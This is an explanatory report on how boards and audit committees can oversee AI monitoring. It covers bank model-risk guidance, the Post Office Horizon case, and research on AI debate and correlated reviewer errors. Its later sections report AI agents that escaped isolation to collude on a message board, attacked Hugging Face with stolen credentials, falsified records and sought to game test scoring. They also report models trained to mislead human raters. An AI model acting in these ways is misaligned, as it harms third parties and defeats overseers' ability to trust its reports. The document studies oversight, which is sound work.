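The main argument against appointing a machine-learning expert to the board is that the other directors may stop asking questions. The expert may know little about purchasing fraud, while a director who knows that a newly acquired subsidiary keeps its own ledger may stay quiet because the subject is "technical". Her knowledge will also go out of date, since a director who last built a model in 2019 has no practical experience of today's language-model monitors. Candidates in the UK might also hesitate, because the law holds directors with special knowledge to a higher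 standard.

On balance, a board that depends heavily on AI monitoring should appoint such a director if it can find a good one, but she should choose and question independent experts, not replace them. The chair can make the other members less likely to defer to her by asking for their questions first. A company with one payments monitor probably doesn't need a board seat for this, and could instead pay an adviser to attend two or three audit committee meetings a year.

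### Effective challenge in bank supervision

Expertise is of little use if nobody has to act on it. In 2011, US bank regulators addressed this problem in guidance on model risk, the danger of losses or bad decisions caused by relying on a model. They called for effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get the model changed. They said this depends on competence, incentives and influence. Challengers need enough technical knowledge to find the faults. They have better incentives if they are separate from the developers and their pay doesn't suffer when they delay a launch. Their influence comes from formal authority and the support of senior people.

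A consultant hired by an audit committee may have the competence and the right incentives, but she has little influence inside the company unless the committee backs her. Internal audit often has plenty of formal authority but too little technical knowledge. A committee can check whether challengers are effective by asking for the last three changes they made to the monitor against the developers' wishes. If there are none, the monitor might be excellent, but more likely the challengers lack influence.

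On 17 April 2026, three US regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance still calls for effective challenge by people with appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". Incentives now come up mainly in a passage about conflicts of interest, for example between the teams that develop a model and those that validate it. Internal audit should judge whether the validation is rigorous, but generally shouldn't repeat it. Banks should also validate vendors' models, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

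In other respects the new guidance is weaker. It is not binding, and regulators will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It gives the board no specific role, whereas the 2011 guidance had a passage on the responsibilities of the board and senior management. IBM Promontory's *Decoding the New Supervisory Guidance for Model Risk Management* concludes that the regulators largely kept the principles but gave less detail.

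The new guidance covers statistical monitors and neural networks that only produce scores. It excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that uses a language model to read staff emails therefore has to decide for itself how to govern the model, guided by its general risk management. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, by themselves.

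This may change. In OCC (2026), one of the three regulators promised a request for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems. It also withdrew a 2021 statement on managing the models that banks use to comply with anti-money-laundering law, including those that monitor customers' payments.

The principle of effective challenge doesn't depend on the type of model, so a bank or a manufacturer could apply it to a language-model monitor. The regulators offer no figures on whether banks that practise it have fewer model failures. The case for it rests on experience, common sense and what has happened to companies without it.

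### Horizon: what the reviewers found

One such company was the UK's Post Office. In 1999 it introduced Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu, in branches run by self-employed sub-postmasters. Horizon was ordinary software, not AI, but the Post Office treated its output as proof. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office generally made the sub-postmaster pay it, and it prosecuted some for theft or false accounting. Around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted, according to *Post Office scandal*, Lloyd's October 2026 report for the Press Association. By 30 September 2026 the government had paid more than £1.7 billion to 14,000 people.

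The fullest analysis of what the board knew is Dawson and Steward's *Reflections on a Selection of Evidence Before the Inquiry* (2024), written for the public inquiry into the scandal. They examined a selection of the evidence and did not try to establish facts, so their criticisms are expert opinion. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) summarises the first volume of the inquiry's report, which covers the harm to sub-postmasters and their compensation. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that this volume also found that Post Office bosses should have known the system was faulty. The rest of the report would not appear before September 2026, according to *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026) on Post Office Scandal, a journalist's blog.

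Sub-postmasters had complained for years about shortfalls they couldn't explain. They also described poor training, unreliable equipment, an inadequate helpdesk and corrections to their accounts that they had not entered. In 2010 these complaints made the board uncomfortable about calling Horizon robust, and the managing director asked the head of branch accounting for a review. The review concluded that Horizon was robust. Its author later told the inquiry that it was "a summary of existing conclusions, not a fresh investigation".

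In January 2012 a non-executive director asked for assurance that the sub-postmasters' claims had no substance. According to the minutes, the general counsel, the company's most senior lawyer, replied that the parent company's internal auditors had audited Horizon, that Deloitte had reviewed their reports, and that the Post Office had won every prosecution that relied on Horizon evidence.

Some of this apparently independent agreement was circular, because a conviction based on Horizon's figures can't confirm that the figures were right. There was also contrary evidence from EY. In its audit for the year to March 2012, it judged that the company's controls over IT system changes and access were ineffective, as it had the year before. The director asked a good question, and the obvious follow-up was whether any auditor had found a problem.

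Later in 2012, under pressure from MPs and journalists, the executives hired a firm called Second Sight to investigate. Apart from the chair, the board had very little to do with the appointment. The parties redrafted the terms of reference several times and never signed a formal engagement letter. Second Sight was supposed to be independent and to work closely with the sub-postmasters, while the Post Office paid and managed it. Dawson and Steward think these aims were bound to conflict.

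Second Sight published an interim report on 8 July 2013. Its first conclusion was that it had "so far found no evidence of system wide (systemic) problems" with the software. But it had completed only four case reviews, too few to rule out a problem across thousands of branches. It also reported two defects that had caused wrong figures at 76 branches, and serious problems getting data from the Post Office. It found that Post Office investigators often concentrated on recovering money without first establishing why it appeared to be missing.

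A week later the Post Office received more alarming written advice from Simon Clarke, a barrister at its outside criminal law firm. Clarke said it was unsafe to rely on a Fujitsu engineer who had been an important prosecution witness. The engineer had known about bugs in Horizon and had not disclosed them to the courts. If Clarke was right, some of the convictions the Post Office had won were in doubt.

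### Horizon: what reached the board

The non-executive directors first heard the substance of Second Sight's findings on 1 July 2013, with no paper to read, in a call they thought was about the company's strategic plan. The chief executive told them that Second Sight had found no systemic issues, that any large system would occasionally have "anomalies", and that the report was not as factual as expected. She had asked colleagues for a milder word than "bugs". According to the minutes, the board's only actions were for the business to press Second Sight to change the report where possible and to prepare a response to any inaccuracies.

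A week later, the executives sent the directors the published report with a memo on the parts they considered misleading or wrong. Dawson and Steward think a summary of the main findings would have been far more appropriate.

The board met on 16 July. The general counsel's four-page paper for the meeting listed concerns that people had gone to prison and that some convictions might be unsafe. It did not summarise Second Sight's report or mention Clarke's advice, although she had known since 3 July that he would call the engineer an unsafe witness. She was not in the room for the discussion, and the chief executive, who had to present the paper at short notice, felt ill-equipped to do so. The non-executives had arrived annoyed with the general counsel about how she had managed the review, which Dawson and Steward believe distracted them from the reviewers' findings.

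The directors could have asked how many cases Second Sight had finished, which convictions relied on Horizon, and who had vouched for the system in court. None of these questions requires knowledge of software. They could also have invited Second Sight to answer in person and insisted that the paper's author attend. The directors had some facts they didn't use, as at Centro, and never received others, as at Star.

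The Post Office's later risk reporting shows how firmly it had settled on one view. In November 2013 the top item on its list of risks was "allegations relating to the integrity of the Horizon system". The list did not include the possibility that the allegations were true and that the Post Office had prosecuted innocent people.

Dawson and Steward think a board with experience of large IT systems and the law, among its members or advisers, would have been more likely to connect the faults in Horizon with the risk to sub-postmasters. But such a board would still have needed to hear about the case of Mrs Wolstenholme, a sub-postmaster. In 2004 the Post Office settled a dispute with her in which an independent IT expert had criticised the system at her branch, and executives did not tell the board.

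In 2019 sub-postmasters won their High Court claim against the Post Office, *Bates v Post Office*. In the second of his two main judgments, Mr Justice Fraser found that the original version of Horizon had not been remotely robust, and that bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. The two sides' IT experts wrote joint statements on where they agreed and disagreed, and lawyers then cross-examined both. The Post Office's expert relied heavily on a statistical argument that bugs were very unlikely to explain the claimants' losses, while the sub-postmasters' expert looked for actual bugs in Fujitsu's own records. Fraser preferred the second approach. This is good evidence that someone who isn't a programmer can choose between experts, although Fraser had long experience of technology disputes and weeks of evidence, which no audit committee will have.

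### Terms of engagement

An audit committee that wants an independent opinion should appoint the expert itself and sign the engagement letter before work starts. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets audit committees of listed companies hire their own advisers at the company's expense. Elsewhere, the committee may need the board to approve a budget.

The scope should define any word the conclusion will depend on. Second Sight was asked to look for "systemic issues", and Post Office executives then used the absence of systemic faults to play down everything else it found. For a payments monitor, the board could ask what share of five named kinds of fraud the monitor catches, and whether investigators close flags correctly. The board should also require the expert to state how much of the planned work she finished and what her review could not have detected, and let her report anything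 serious she finds outside the scope.

The expert will need the data, the closed case files, the vendor's test results, and interviews with the people who run the monitor. She should also speak to people who dispute its results, such as suppliers whose payments it has blocked, because they may know about faults that the developers don't. The letter should require her to list in her report every request that management refused or answered late. Bodkin and colleagues describe a voluntary checklist, AEF-1, that outside evaluators of AI systems can use to show they had a basic level of independence and access. A committee could adapt it but would have to add access to the developers and the code, which the checklist doesn't require.

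She should send her report to the committee and to management at the same time, with a summary she has written herself. She should then present it in person and spend part of the meeting alone with the committee. Management can reply in a separate paper. Only the committee should be able to end her contract or reduce her fee, since Post Office executives discussed ending Second Sight's work early after losing confidence in it.

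Management should have a chance to correct factual mistakes in an expert's draft, but the committee should receive a list of the changes management requested, showing which ones the expert accepted and why. Where the two sides still disagree, the minutes should record both positions and what evidence would settle the matter. For example, if the data team believes the monitor catches 80% of fictitious suppliers and the expert believes it catches half, the minutes should give both figures, the reason for the difference, and the date by which a new seeded test will show which estimate is closer.

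## Using AI critics and opposing arguments

Few audit committees can afford two human experts for every monitoring paper. An AI model could read the case files on all 10,790 flags and write the arguments against management's conclusion for much less. But the committee can't inspect that model any more than it can inspect the monitor, so it needs some reason to believe the objections.

AI researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising a system that knows more than its supervisors do. It matters to them mainly because developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and those ratings stop being useful once people can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A committee judging a monitor has the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

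### Critic, debate and single adviser

In the simplest arrangement, one model gives an answer, a second model acts as critic and lists the answer's faults, and a judge who knows less than either model decides whether to accept the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies a version in which a weaker judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument about that answer. The paper's main aim is to produce better training signals for models, not to help people make decisions.

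In a debate, each side has an advocate. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so the honest side should usually win. Irving and colleagues proposed this method in 2018, and Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judge first read a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and wrote down how likely each seemed. Each debater then defended one answer. The debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time and then took turns replying, while the judge asked questions and decided when to end the debate.

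Researchers use the third arrangement, consultancy, mostly for comparison. A single adviser argues for one answer, and the judge questions the adviser. The experimenters choose the answer at random, so the adviser is wrong half the time and the judge doesn't know when. This is harsher than real life, where advisers are usually right more often, but it shows how much an opponent adds. A committee that hears only from management also has a single adviser, although management is normally more honest than the adviser in these experiments.

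### When the debaters can quote the evidence

Michael and colleagues used difficult questions about short science fiction stories. The debaters had read the story, but the judge had not. Most of the 19 participants belonged to New York University's debating team. Debaters could show the judge short passages, which software marked as genuine quotations.

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of sessions with a single human adviser. In the debates, they saw only about 3.5% of the story on average. The single advisers quoted slightly more of the text per round than the debaters did, but their judges did worse because a dishonest adviser could quote accurately while leaving out the passage that mattered. In 52% of the mistakes with a single adviser, the judge never got the key evidence from the adviser. A monitoring paper full of accurate references can likewise mislead a committee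 by leaving out key evidence.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time with a debate and 80% with a single AI adviser. GPT-4 repeated quotations, rarely engaged with its opponent's argument, and defended wrong answers so badly that judges often recognized them as wrong.

Better models changed the result within a few months. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of stories with GPT-4-Turbo as the debater. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing a single adviser, and 60% with no help. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. Judges' answers were less reliable when they were less than 75% sure. Excluding those answers left 65% of the questions, and judges answered 94% of these correctly.

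These results depend heavily on the debaters knowing something the judge didn't and being able to prove it by quoting. Suppose one debater claims that the captain died in the crash and the other quotes a line the captain speaks afterwards. The judge can settle the matter without expertise, provided they are confident that the line is real. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, the dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right.

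### Contested facts

Directors may have strong opinions about their own company, whereas people are unlikely to have them about an obscure science fiction story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues used claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) because people may already have strong opinions about them. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views and half sceptical of those views, and ran 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser. GPT-4o argued every side and had reference sources to cite.

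Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. People with mainstream views benefited most from having a debate instead of a single adviser, gaining 15 percentage points. Sceptics gained about 5 points, which could have been chance.

The danger of relying on a single adviser is clearest among judges who started with the right answer. About half of them gave it up when their adviser argued for the wrong one. A confident but mistaken finance director might sway a committee in a similar way, although its members know the finance director and can ask for documents, which these judges could not do.

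### When the gap is one of skill

The most recent experiment is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude Opus 4.5 debated ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life". The researchers collected 507 judgments from people without expertise in these subjects, each of whom saw one debate or one adviser. The debaters' advantage was that they knew more and argued better, not that they had hidden text to quote.

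Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. The improvement after debate is statistically significant but probably smaller than it looks, because the debate group began well below the 50% expected from guessing. Even random changes of mind would have tended to raise its accuracy. Judging by the percentages, the group had about 92 people, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing.

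| Experiment | Who debated | What the debaters had | Right after debate | Right after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | The story, with verified quotations | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | The story, with verified quotations | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | The story, with verified quotations | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Reference sources to cite | 70% | 60% |
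| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | More knowledge and skill | 58% | 49% |

Judges were much more accurate when debaters could quote a text than when they could only argue, although the rows are not strictly comparable because the questions differed in difficulty. Other research is consistent with this. Carro and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which debate did not consistently help judges who had the same information as the debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Elasky and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate between models not specially trained for it helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

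Oversight is harder when the gap in skill is wider. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues compared four games that test oversight. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but success fell in all four games as the supervised system grew stronger. Michael and colleagues had already warned that some questions may lead to arguments too complicated for the judge to follow. In that case, the best outcome is for the judge to realise that she can't decide.

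Directors can check only some criticisms of a payments monitor themselves. If an AI critic claims that the monitor was never given a subsidiary's ledger, it can point to the bank reconciliation, and a director can check it. But if the critic claims that the monitor's neural network scores new suppliers unreliably because of how the developers trained it, the directors can't settle the point by reading the arguments, however well both sides make them. They need a test or a human expert.

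None of these experiments used audit work or tested a lone critic with human judges. The case for giving an audit committee an AI critic therefore rests on analogy, and is strongest for objections that somebody can check by looking up the facts.

### Persuasion without truth

Khan and colleagues tested how persuasiveness affects the accuracy of AI judges by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, because the extra skill helped the honest side more. But when a single adviser argued unopposed, greater persuasiveness made the judges less accurate. An eloquent AI summary may therefore be worse for a committee than a clumsy one if nobody argues against it.

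Training can make this problem worse. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model to produce answers that people rate highly. If people can't spot a mistake, the model gets the same reward for hiding it as for avoiding it.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that this happens in practice. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. People approved of more answers and programs after the models were trained, but correctness barely improved. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one of the reading tests, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points. The models had learned to invent or select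 supporting evidence, and to write incorrect programs that passed the simple tests people tend to run.

These numbers are much less reliable than they look. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that the training had cut most of the passages short. In about 86% to 88% of the reading examples, the model couldn't have found the right answer in the text that was left. The automated judge that assigned rewards hadn't seen the passage, so it could judge answers only by how plausible they sounded. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the misleading behaviour disappeared.

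They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the part with human evaluators, so they haven't shown that the original effect was zero. They agree that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback. The strength of the effect under normal training remains in doubt.

The faulty experiment is still useful because a vendor could easily make the same mistake. If the vendor trains an email monitor to write reasons that investigators accept, and never checks whether the investigators were right, the monitor will learn to write acceptable reasons whether or not they are correct. An audit committee can ask the vendor what it rewarded during training and how it knew that the rewarded answers were correct.

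Debate might help with training too, though the evidence is mixed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that models trained through debate did less reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training improved accuracy in mathematics but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

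### Reviewers that miss the same faults

A second AI reviewer is useful only if it catches things the first one misses. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, 4% of faults (20% × 20%) will get past both on average. If they miss exactly the same faults, 20% will get past both, the same as with one reviewer.

Real pairs fall in between. Statisticians measure the overlap with a correlation, which is 0 for independent misses and 1 for identical ones. If two reviewers each miss 20%, the share they both miss is 4% plus 16% times the correlation.

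Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured such correlations in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They had language models choose the better of two answers and compared the choices with trusted ones. Three of the most capable models, from the GPT, Claude and Grok families, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have with independent errors. The table applies two of the measured correlations to the invented reviewers.

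| Correlation | Example | Share both miss | Missed out of 1,000 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent reviewers | 4% | 40 |
| 0.07 | A leading model and a smaller downloadable one | 5% | 51 |
| 0.56 | GPT, Claude and Grok models | 13% | 130 |
| 1 | Reviewers with identical misses | 20% | 200 |

Finding faults in an audit file is a different task from choosing between two answers, so the figures for a committee's reviewers could be higher or lower.

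Buying the second reviewer from another company may not help much. In Hossain and colleagues' main comparison, leading models from different vendors had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Google models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially higher correlation between models from the same developer, so a different vendor is still the better choice. Both studies found that accurate models tend to share more of their errors.

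A critic that uses a different type of model may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with another kind of AI judge, called a decision model. The language models also made nearly all the mistakes that one decision model had made confidently.

When a leading model was paired with a smaller one, their errors were far more independent, but the smaller models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A committee that used a smaller model as a critic would probably receive many more mistaken objections. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how quickly staff can dismiss those objections.

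Shared errors also make a panel's unanimous verdict weaker evidence. Hossain and colleagues calculated that ten judges, made from five downloadable models with two sets of instructions each, provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models together provided about as much as 1.4. If management reports that three AI systems all approved the monitor's conclusion, the committee should count that as little more than one approval.

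The company can use the 60 improper payments it planted in its seeded test to measure how often the monitor and the second reviewer miss the same ones. If each misses 12 and their errors are independent, they should have about two or three misses in common. If they have ten in common, the second reviewer catches only two of the payments the monitor missed, so the company is paying for a second check that adds little to the first.

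### Who should judge the arguments

Having a third model judge the debate would save the directors' time, but the evidence is discouraging. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges weaker than the debaters. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma, a small downloadable model, fell from 72% to 48%.

People did better, especially when the researchers combined their votes. After a debate, majority votes by small groups were right 62.5% of the time, and votes weighted by each person's confidence were right 65.3%. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. The voting figures come from a reanalysis of judgments collected for other parts of the study, so they deserve less weight than a separate experiment would. But they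 suggest that committee members should write down their own conclusions, with a confidence level, before anyone speaks.

Confidence was a useful but limited guide to accuracy. People who were at least 75% sure after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all participants. But judges in the earlier experiments by Michael and by Rahman were overconfident when they felt most certain. If most committee members are unsure after reading both sides, they should ask for more evidence before voting.

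### How a committee could use an AI critic

A committee that wants to try this will find few examples to copy. Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there was "no documented case" of frontier AI laboratories using scalable oversight protocols in production. This is their own assessment of what laboratories have published, and a laboratory could be using debate internally without having said so. The claim also leaves room for other ways of using AI to check AI. The same paper cites a description of Anthropic's software development in which automatic reviews are one of the safeguards. Ordinary automated review differs from the arrangements in these experiments, which are designed to help a weaker judge decide between arguments.

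The FRC's 2026 guidance for technical teams at audit firms suggests having one language model review another's work, because different models may have different abilities and biases. It adds that even the same model can give a meaningful review if its instructions set different priorities. The guidance also recommends human review or oversight, since some risk of error always remains.

For the payments monitor, internal audit could give the critic the committee paper, the bank reconciliation, the monitor's specification, the record of how management chose the threshold, and the case files. The critic should come from a different vendor than the monitor's model, and someone needs to check that the company can legally share the data with that vendor.

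A model asked to "review this paper" may produce a polite summary. The committee should instead ask it to argue that the conclusion is wrong or that the evidence doesn't support it, and to cite a record for every objection. A useful objection might read: "The file omits the subsidiary bought in March. Line 14 of the reconciliation shows £3.2 million paid from a bank account that does not appear in the file." A director can check line 14 herself. Staff should send back an objection like "The monitoring approach may lack robustness", because it cites no record for her to check.

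Simple software can confirm that each quotation appears in the record, as it did in the story experiments. It can't detect selective quotation, so management should answer each objection in writing and cite its own records, which gives the committee something close to a debate. If the objection and the reply rest on the same document, members can read it themselves.

A model told to find fault will usually find some, even in a sound paper, so twelve objections are no more worrying than three. Debate can also make a weak case look stronger than it is. In the experiments, each answer was equally likely to be right, but most of the conclusions a committee receives may well be correct. Members should give weight to objections that hold up when checked against the records, not to the mere existence of an opposing case.

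Before relying on the critic, internal audit could test it on ten old monitoring papers, after adding a known error to five of them. If the critic finds four of the five errors and staff can dismiss its mistaken objections in an hour or so, it is probably worth using. If it finds only one, the committee shouldn't be reassured when the critic finds no fault with a paper.

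## Overseeing automated monitoring inside AI companies

AI companies already use AI to check AI, on a far larger scale than the manufacturer would. Their agents write code and run experiments faster than staff can read the results, so the companies use models to monitor the agents and rate how much of the research AI is doing. Directors, outside reviewers and the public then receive a few figures, much like the audit committee with its one line about a million payments. But here the monitor may be the same model as the agents it checks, and agents can sometimes evade monitoring.

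### What the monitors cover

Anthropic published unusually detailed figures in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. One monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out. Another reads the transcripts (logs of what an agent did and wrote) afterwards and flags some of them.

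| Stage | Volume | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Check before each action | More than 1 billion decisions in August, of which about one in 47,000 was blocked | Software |
| Check of transcripts afterwards | About 100,000 flagged each week | Software |
| Second review of the flagged transcripts | About 50 passed on each week | Software |
| Final review | About 50 each week | People |

People therefore see about one flagged transcript in 2,000. That may be sensible if the rest are trivial, but no one can work out precision or recall from the volumes alone. Anthropic could find out more by having people read a random sample of the flagged transcripts that software set aside. If they read 300 and found nothing serious, there could still be up to about 1,000 serious cases a week among the rest, by the rule of three.

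The claim that a monitor checks every action also applies to only one platform, so a director should ask what monitoring runs on the others. Anthropic has had a coverage gap before, in a different system. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's safety filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms it used to collect human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off blocking and logging, so there were no flags to review. A coverage figure based on the logs would have left out all of those exchanges.

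Monitoring can also find a problem too late. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts for incidents, and its software flagged 9.2 million for closer review. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that the company still took until August to find an incident from January.

OpenAI has reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that this shows little if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI wants companies to report what share of their models' output they monitor and how long they take to detect an attack. It also wants them to run what amounts to a seeded test, using made-up transcripts of attacks, and to publish the share that reaches human reviewers and the share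 of those that the reviewers escalate.

The recall of a monitoring process depends on both the software and the people who review what it flags. Suppose a company plants 100 attack transcripts, the software sends 80 to reviewers, and the reviewers escalate 60 of those. The whole process has a recall of 60%, but measuring the software alone would give 80%.

Bodkin and colleagues describe a complementary proposal to study defects after they are found, recording how serious each was, how long it went unnoticed, and how much human and automated review it had passed through. This would show where real reviews fail, but it would miss any defects that nobody found.

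OpenAI has also promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. It disclosed the first six in September 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. If the number of reports rises, such behaviour may have become more common, or the company may be looking harder for it.

### Who receives the findings

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI said in 2024 could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 required executives to send their decision and the evidence to the board and the Trust before going ahead with a model that might be dangerous.

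These arrangements were designed mainly for decisions to release or develop a model, but some of the risk now comes from models that only the company uses. Most of the agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. A committee that looked only at launches might never have discussed that model. Directors and trustees should ask for regular reports on internal use. They should also find out which of the 50 or so transcripts that people read each week would reach them, and who decides.

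Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate human activity and judge it by whether harm becomes rarer or less severe. By that definition, software that blocks 21,000 actions a month is a useful safeguard but not human oversight, and that count doesn't show how much harm the software prevented. A board needs to know what the blocked agents were trying to do and what people changed as a result.

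### METR's access to the Hugging Face evidence

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

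OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their 91-page analysis appeared on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out what the investigators could see, so it is a useful example for overseers judging an outside review.

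Three investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and whether they collaborated. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed, and METR found that it had. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and METR thinks agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

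The investigators did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. An OpenAI director would probably want answers to those questions most. OpenAI also set the period under investigation, which ended on 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day, but agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems afterwards.

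METR initially had two days on site and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out the limits of this data in its draft reports, OpenAI invited the team back twice, for a total of six days. On the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. METR reviewed about 1,300 transcripts in all and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

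To check whether the transcripts were complete, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action in the transcripts that had posted each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the message board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it because many had gaps. When a company has chosen which records to provide, a committee can ask an expert to run the same check. Even if all 100 messages matched, up to about 3% of all messages could still be missing from the records.

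METR still could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, or search OpenAI's systems itself. It had to request data and rely on OpenAI's statement that nobody had redacted the transcripts, though it saw no evidence of redaction.

### How METR analysed the material, and how sure it was

Many transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that also ran the other 5% or so of the agents in the attack. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI supplied for free.

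The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were hard to check. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, and that agent suggested the first may have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the change. METR saw no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied, but could not rule it out.

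METR thinks a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation by hand in the time available. METR is therefore less confident about this incident than about simpler ones, and its confidence varies between conclusions.

| Conclusion | How firmly METR states it | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the main board, and about 700 joined the attack | As a finding, in round numbers | The records have small gaps |
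| Nearly all the agents ran on the research model or GPT-5.6 Sol | As what the evidence indicates | A few could have run on other models |
| The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal answers | As what "seemed" to be the motive | It depends on the agents' written reasoning and on AI summaries |
| About 7% of the transcripts contain small falsifications by the agents | As probably an underestimate | The software missed some known cases |
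| The agents did not falsify their records on a larger scale | As likely but unproven | A successful falsification might leave no trace |

The counts are more reliable than the account of motives. Investigators can trace a message to the agent that sent it, but an agent's written reasoning can leave out what influenced the agent. An overseer who reads only the summary could easily give both the same weight.

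### Was the investigation independent?

METR took no payment beyond the free computing. But OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the engagement, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR states on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also admits that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders, though it stands by its findings.

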